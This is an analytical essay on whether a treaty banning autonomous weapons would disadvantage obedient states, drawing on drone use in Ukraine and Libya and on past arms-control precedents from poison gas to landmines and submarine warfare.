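The guidance spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance, which Breaking Defense (2025) estimated would bring a twelve-fold increase in killing power. That looks too high, because if half the drones hit four times as often and the total stays the same, hits rise by a factor of 2.5. By 2026 some fixed-wing drones that strike well behind the front also had the guidance, according to Trench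 Art. One of these, the American-designed Hornet, costs $6,000 and flies more than 100 kilometres. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes it as piloted through two cameras, with AI doing part of the work.

AI guidance has not worked equally well everywhere. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Both armies had trouble with AI guidance then and bought more drones controlled through an optical fibre, which nobody can jam. A Ukrainian pilot interviewed by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on rough ground. Fibre-optic drones would remain legal under a ban, and they can now reach targets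 up to 30 kilometres from the front, according to Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*.

A drone that could find mobile targets, such as missile launchers, by itself deep in jammed territory would have a real advantage over anything the ban permits. Last-stage guidance doesn't help if the enemy jams a wide area and the link fails before the pilot has found a target, and fibre-optic cables have limited reach. An army that kept the ban could still attack fixed targets, because a person can choose the factory or airfield before launch and the drone can find its way by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes.

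### Drones that choose their own targets

Russia has probably started to close that gap. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run targeting software, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. The drones also appeared to coordinate in groups by recognising markings painted on one another.

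The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was a cheaper type, the Molniya. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that investigators believe an operator programmed it to fly to a petrol station, where it was meant to pick out the propane tanks by itself. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. That is a further advantage, because many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade these detectors.

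The attack was a poor demonstration of military value. The drone never reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), and others in the attack did not explode. Whether a ban would cover the drone depends on whether the target was the petrol station, which a person chose, or the tank, which a machine chose.

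Ukraine's defence ministry requires a human to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media, but Ukraine skipped that step in its 2024 quadcopter trial. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, Meduza reports. Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, is thus already exploring alternatives to a rule it set for itself. Hoskins thinks any country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has.

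Reports disagree on whether fully autonomous weapons exist yet, partly because they define them differently. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026) counts only drones that can each navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. Nobody has published a hit rate for drones that choose their own targets. How much a state would lose in battle by keeping the ban depends on how far that rate exceeds the 70 to 80 percent that drones already achieve when a human chooses the target.

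People on both sides of the argument cite the war in Ukraine. *The autonomous arms race in the Russia-Ukraine war* (The Strategist, 2026) argues that whichever side leads in autonomous systems will have the advantage, which is a reason not to give them up. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) argues for restraining the same drones before they spread.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier case has a similar history. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones had attacked the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar there a year before. One of the drones it named was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

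The panel established that the drone was in Libya, but it did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that the drone was in autonomous mode when it attacked. Many news stories nevertheless reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said afterwards that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, although STM had marketed it as an autonomous attack drone. The panel also described the Kargu-2 as one of several weapons that harried Haftar's troops, so nobody can tell from the report how much its autonomy contributed.

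Campaigners cite Libya as proof that autonomous weapons are already in use and that a law is overdue. Opponents can reply that the drone reached the battlefield despite an arms embargo, which counts against relying on international rules. The opponents' argument is somewhat better supported, because it depends only on the drone having been there, not on it having been used autonomously.

### The arms makers and the Pentagon

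Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, he asked where the moral high ground was in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. He implied that a smarter weapon would spare the bus. Most states have already banned antipersonnel mines, though several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the treaty that bans them. Luckey's comparison gives a fair reason to replace mines with something better, but it does not show that the replacement must choose its own targets.

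Luckey has also said that America's adversaries are waging a "shadow campaign" at the UN to trick Western countries into giving up AI weapons. That is hard to reconcile with Russia's conduct in Geneva, where it opposed even the word "negotiate". He has also said that armies without weapons able to get past Russian or Chinese jamming would have to use bigger bombs. This is partly true, but last-stage guidance already gets past much of the jamming.

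Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells targeting software to the US military. In a 2023 New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, he argued that America's adversaries would not stop to debate whether to develop military AI: "They will proceed." The Austrian foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg later used the same comparison, but to warn of an uncontrollable arms race, calling autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" (War Room, 2025).

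Both men's companies would lose business under a strict ban, which is a reason to check their claims but does not refute them. Karp is probably right that rivals will keep developing military AI. But the essay defends military AI in general, most of which a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow, and it does not estimate what a rival would gain from the prohibited part.

The Pentagon now argues similarly. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race that the fastest side would win. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned systems. If each side reasons this way, they will race just because they expect a race.

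### Robert Work's human-machine teams

In December 2015, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave a reason to think that the side that obeyed a ban might win anyway, though he later made a moral case against the campaign for one. He said in a speech that authoritarian governments would be drawn to fully automated forces because they distrust their own people. The United States would pair people with machines, and he expected the pairs to be better than machines alone. His example was freestyle chess, in which amateurs with ordinary computers had beaten both grandmasters and stronger machines.

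If this is true, a ban puts its members at little disadvantage, since it prohibits an inferior way of fighting. But the chess example is out of date, because chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. War is far less orderly than chess, and soldiers can still recognise kinds of decoy or surrender that are new to the software. This advantage shrinks as software improves, however, and Work himself did not rely on it entirely. In 2016 he said that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. He also made exceptions from the start for tasks such as missile defence.

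Stuart Russell instead concluded from such statements that if the United States does not want weapons that kill without human control, it loses nothing by promising not to build them, and it gains whatever restraint the treaty imposes on others. On this view, even a treaty that some states break is better than none. His argument holds for states that would abstain anyway, such as those with the law-abiding armies that Anderson and Waxman described. It is weaker for the United States, whose directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit them and whose planners want to keep the option in case a rival builds them first.

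### The arms-race argument

Russell also helped lead a broader reply, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015 and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. It called for a partial ban, covering offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control but not defensive systems. The signatories argued that if one major power built the weapons, others would follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow," and reach terrorists and dictators. The power that started the race would then face the same weapons in many more hands.

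In 2017 the heads of more than 100 robotics and AI companies sent a similar warning to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, writing that the development of these weapons would be hard to reverse once it began. The signatories of a 2018 pledge went further and promised not to help make lethal autonomous weapons.

The prediction about cost has held up well. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian part that costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider, Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but says it cannot trace what resellers do with it. Cheap parts also weaken the case for a treaty, because a ban cannot keep civilian computers away from a terrorist group. But a ban might prevent armies from mass-producing finished weapons that others could buy, steal or copy.

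A government faces four possible outcomes: neither side builds autonomous weapons, both do, only it does, or only its rival does. Almost any government would rank the last one worst, so whether the argument should persuade it depends on how it ranks the other three.

| Situation | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only we build | Both abstain | Both build | Only the rival builds |
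| Assurance game | Both abstain | Only we build | Both build | Only the rival builds |
| Deadlock | Only we build | Both build | Both abstain | Only the rival builds |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a ban needs inspections and penalties strong enough to change how states rank the outcomes, while in an assurance game trust can be enough. In a deadlock, both states prefer an arms race to mutual restraint, so no treaty is worth having. If the open letters are right that everyone is worse off when everyone builds, states are not in a deadlock. But the letters don't show whether a state would do better by building alone than under mutual restraint, which is the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

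The temptation to break a ban depends on the weapon. A state would want an autonomous drone that can find missile launchers despite heavy jamming even if its rival had none, which makes that case a prisoner's dilemma. Cheap swarms that hunt people are a better candidate for an assurance game, in which each side prefers to go without the weapon if the other does. That holds at least for a major power that already has strong conventional forces and would suffer if militias got the swarms. Missile defence may be close to deadlock, since both sides want it. A partial ban, unlike a total one, can treat these three cases differently.

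Even in an assurance game, a state needs some trust in its rival to keep the ban. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4, building alone at 3 and mutual building at 2, and let S be the value of being the only one to abstain. If q is the probability that the rival abstains, restraint is the better choice when 4q + S(1 − q) > 3q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to q/(1 − q) > 2 − S. With S = 1, the state must be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will abstain. If abstaining alone would be a disaster, say S = −4, it must be more than about 86 percent sure. The numbers are invented, but they show why permitted weapons matter so much. Guided drones with human-chosen targets and good defences raise S, so a state that has them can keep the ban with less confidence in its rival.

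### What the public thinks

The US commission feared that a treaty would put pressure mainly on democracies. Surveys show wide opposition to the weapons. In a late-2020 Ipsos poll for campaigners, 61 percent of nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries opposed using them in war and 21 percent were in favour. Majorities in the United States, Russia and China were opposed. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention and that the UN was reviewing them, but did not mention that a rival might have them. The poll was conducted online, and in several countries, including China, the samples were more urban and better educated than the population.

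In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported experiments that gave Americans different versions of the same survey. Those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. Support for using the weapons also rose when they would protect American troops.

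In later experiments on Americans, published in 2024, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes also depend heavily on whether people think the machines make more mistakes than human-operated weapons. None of these researchers asked whether a country should stay in a treaty that a rival was breaking. But Horowitz's result suggests that voters would not hold their government to a ban for long once a rival's violation became public. The commission's fear that democracies alone would stay disarmed therefore applies mainly to violations that stay secret.

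## How earlier weapons treaties coped with cheats and holdouts

Campaigners for a ban answer the objection by pointing to earlier bans. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) notes that opponents of the landmine and cluster munition treaties also said such bans would never be possible, and that many states then joined and generally complied. It argues that a ban would also stigmatise the weapon, which would influence even governments and armed groups that never joined. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition Human Rights Watch helped to found, makes the same case.

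This is a good reply to people who say that states would never sign, but a weaker one to the fear that a ban would disarm only the states that obey it, because one violation by a powerful enemy can matter more than compliance by a hundred other states.

### Poison gas

In 1899 the European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French trenches, where it killed or injured about 6,000 troops. When the Allies protested, Germany answered that the agreement covered only projectiles. Germany had already fired gas shells twice, but they had not worked.

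Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 achieved surprise but brought no lasting advantage. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of why some attempts to restrict weapons succeed, reports that German troops were reluctant to advance into their own gas and failed to exploit the gap in the Allied line. Britain used chlorine itself at the Battle of Loos five months later.

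The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but it had no inspectors and let states keep their stocks. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first. All the major powers had chemical weapons in the Second World War, yet they hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth think this was because each side knew that gas would bring retaliation in kind without changing the outcome.

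The protocol did not protect countries that could not retaliate. Italy gassed Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined it. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas against China. Iraq, a member, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that gas had been used, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as responsible until 1986 and never imposed sanctions for it. These cases support the objection, because the victims could not respond in kind and other states did little to help them.

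A similar protocol could ban the use of autonomous weapons but let states keep developing them, so that members could retaliate. Human Rights Watch opposes this because armies are tempted to use weapons they already have. The First World War supports its view, since Germany developed gas weapons partly out of fear that France would use them first.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans possession, and it has inspectors. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

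Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything it had. Its forces went on using chlorine, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase days later. International investigators blamed the Syrian government within seven months, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, more than three years after the investigators' finding.

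Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its last declared chemical weapons. Six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Inspectors confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies both accusations.

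Russia's violations have hurt Ukraine, because gas can drive soldiers out of their trenches and into artillery fire. But gas has not decided the war, and neither Ukraine nor its allies have responded by building chemical weapons. Masks and ordinary weapons counter gas well enough. States that joined a ban on autonomous weapons would need permitted weapons that worked as well against drones.

### Secret programmes in the Soviet Union and Russia

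The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons entirely but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

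Detection therefore largely failed for 17 years. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but it lost no war or territory as a result, because the Soviet Union never used its arsenal against it. Germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States could have answered a large attack with nuclear weapons. A secret stock of targeting software would be more useful than germs, since an army could use it on the first day of an ordinary war, when a nuclear threat would hardly be credible.

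Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose military and commercial secrets. Armies have the same reasons to keep inspectors away from their drone software.

Russia also cheated on a treaty that covered a more useful weapon. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States formally accused Russia of violations in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile. The years of delay had put it at little disadvantage because, here too, the treaty had always allowed substitutes, in this case similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

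### Blinding lasers

Human Rights Watch considers the closest precedent to be the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which CCW members agreed to before any army had deployed the weapon. The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale at the time, but no state is known to have used such a weapon in war since.

Critics call the ban on blinding lasers a weak precedent because armies gave up so little. Scharre and Lamberth note that the protocol still permits lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which serve much the same military purpose. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ, but argues that the case for an early ban is stronger for autonomous weapons because they would revolutionise war. That may be a good reason to want a ban, but it also makes one harder to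 get and keep, since states rarely give up a weapon they expect to transform war.

The protocol does offer a lesson in drafting, since Scharre and Lamberth find that early bans last longer when they prohibit a purpose, such as blinding people, than when they rely on technical details, which soon become out of date.

### Landmines

The landmine treaty is the best test of a ban with powerful holdouts. Efforts to agree a ban first failed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where only 14 states supported one in 1995. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It prohibits antipersonnel mines, which are set off by a person's presence or contact, but allows anti-vehicle mines. The Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons similarly separates weapons aimed at people from those aimed at vehicles.

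The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. By 2022, however, 164 states had joined, and governments had removed or destroyed more than 53 million of the mines. The stigma against the mines influenced at least one holdout, the United States, which promised in 2014 not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. But in late 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, which suggests that the stigma weakens when a friendly country is losing ground.

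Ukraine had probably already broken the Ottawa treaty. In early 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces had apparently scattered thousands of small antipersonnel mines around Izium while Russia occupied the city in 2022. Russia had been using such mines widely. This did not break the Ottawa treaty, which Russia never joined, but Russia has joined a CCW protocol that restricts their use.

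Five other members then left lawfully:

| State | Gave notice | Left | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A greater military threat from Russia and Belarus; more freedom in choosing how to defend NATO's eastern border |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The long-term threat from Russia; lessons from the war in Ukraine |
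| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The same as the Baltic states, with which it had announced its plan |

Russia had never joined the mine ban treaty, and the five states that left had accepted that until its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. None of them left because another member had cheated. After giving notice, they had to wait six months for their withdrawal to take effect. Finland also had to rebuild its stock, because it had destroyed about a million mines. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that European countries are again planning for these mines.

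Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. The CCW has a similar rule on withdrawal, so an invaded member of a protocol on autonomous weapons could also be unable to leave until the war ended.

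Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links this to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria, so most of it did not come from the five departures from the treaty. The governments of Myanmar and Syria were both outside the treaty when their forces laid mines.

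### Which cases resemble autonomous weapons

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value matters more. To make an agreement work, states need a clear rule that armies can follow in battle, a way to see whether others obey it, and the cooperation of every state that matters. In wartime, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than the law does.

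The failed rules on submarines are a close precedent for a ban on drones that search for targets under jamming. Before the First World War, naval law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to ensure the crew's safety. A submarine had to surface to do this, which made it easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for survivors. German submarines mostly obeyed at first. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and by 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. States reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936, but the rules broke down again in the Second World War. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

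Submarines that obeyed the rules gave up their main advantage. A requirement that a person always be able to switch off a drone could have the same effect when communications are jammed.

The table rates each case on military value and on how easily others can tell a prohibited weapon, or a prohibited use, from a permitted one.

| Weapon | Military value | Telling it apart | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
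| Poison gas | Low against troops with masks | Fairly easy after use | Mostly kept, with violations against victims who could not retaliate |
| Biological weapons | Low in battle | Hard, because laboratories have peaceful uses | A large secret programme, but no known Soviet attack |
| Blinding lasers | Low while dazzlers are legal | Fairly hard | No known use in war |
| Antipersonnel mines | High on a long land border | Easy | Most members complied, and five left under threat |
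| Submarines against merchant ships | Very high | Easy after an attack | Rules collapsed in both world wars |
| Drones that find their own targets | Possibly high under jamming | Very hard | No treaty yet |

These drones have the two worst features in the table. They may be valuable in battle, as submarines were, and a secret stock could be as hard to find as the Soviet biological programme. A ban on weapons that attack people is more promising, because they seem more horrible and armies have other ways to attack infantry. But it could be harder to verify than the ban on antipersonnel mines, which are recognisable objects, because a drone that attacks people may differ from one that attacks tanks only in its list of targets.

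Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans tend to last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This counts against a partial ban, but the landmine treaty suggests a way around the problem. Its rule is absolute ("never under any circumstances"), and it puts the exceptions in the definition of a mine. A treaty could likewise ban all autonomous weapons designed to target people and leave the others outside its definition.

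### A treaty without the great powers

Austria and several Latin American countries have led efforts to negotiate binding rules. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and Austria hosted a conference with a similar aim in 2024. When Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Panama and three partners made their formal proposal in October 2026, they still wanted a protocol inside the CCW. They asked for 25 days of talks in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The weak mandate that the CCW adopted in November gives them a reason to negotiate outside it, as Canada did with mines.

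States that negotiated a ban outside the CCW would start from a stronger position than Canada did with landmines. About 100 states now say they want a binding instrument, compared with the 14 that supported a landmine ban in 1995. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states that accept the draft text developed in the CCW since 2024 as a basis for negotiations. Outside the CCW, neither Russia nor the United States could veto the result.

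A ban would not bind states that refused to join, and the disadvantage to members would depend on where they are. New Zealand and Ireland have no hostile neighbour with a large drone force and would give up little by joining. If Finland and Poland joined, they would face Russian drones that choose their own targets without being allowed to use such drones themselves. Both have just left the landmine treaty because of Russia and would probably stay out of this one too. The treaty might then consist mainly of states that were unlikely to use the weapons anyway.

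Negotiators could reduce the risk for exposed countries by letting members withdraw quickly, even in wartime, or by releasing a member from the ban if an enemy attacked it with prohibited weapons, as the reservations to the 1925 protocol did. Such a release would help only if members kept the software ready, which would also make it easier for them to abandon the ban suddenly. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions deals with another worry by explicitly allowing members to fight alongside allies that have not joined.

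That convention also shows how stigma can affect a holdout. The United States never joined, but its last maker of cluster bombs, Textron, stopped producing them in 2016 as orders fell and political opposition made sales difficult. Even so, the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Stigma would probably have less effect on the supply of autonomous drones, because their computers and cameras are ordinary civilian products.

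### Promises without a treaty

States can also make promises that are not legally binding. Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status has made little or no difference to whether arms control succeeds. Countries have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from an arms race in anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement.

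The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Under it, governments should review new weapons for legality, test them throughout their use, train their operators and have senior officials oversee the most serious applications. Governments should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons or provide for inspections. By late 2024, nearly 60 states, many of them American allies, had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

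A state that followed the declaration would give up almost no advantage in battle, so the objection that a ban puts obedient states at a disadvantage hardly applies. For the same reason, the declaration does little to restrain a rival. It has also lost standing because its sponsor now puts more weight on speed and opposes international rules on military AI. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a similar statement of principles, and the United States and China did not.

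The United States and China discussed military AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The White House did publish a narrower agreement from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

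The Shenzhen understanding's vagueness is a bigger problem than its lack of a treaty text, since informal restraint has sometimes held. A commander who sends a drone to attack whatever it finds in a certain area is "involved" in the decision, even though the drone chooses the target. Both countries could therefore keep the promise and still build the weapons that campaigners want to ban.
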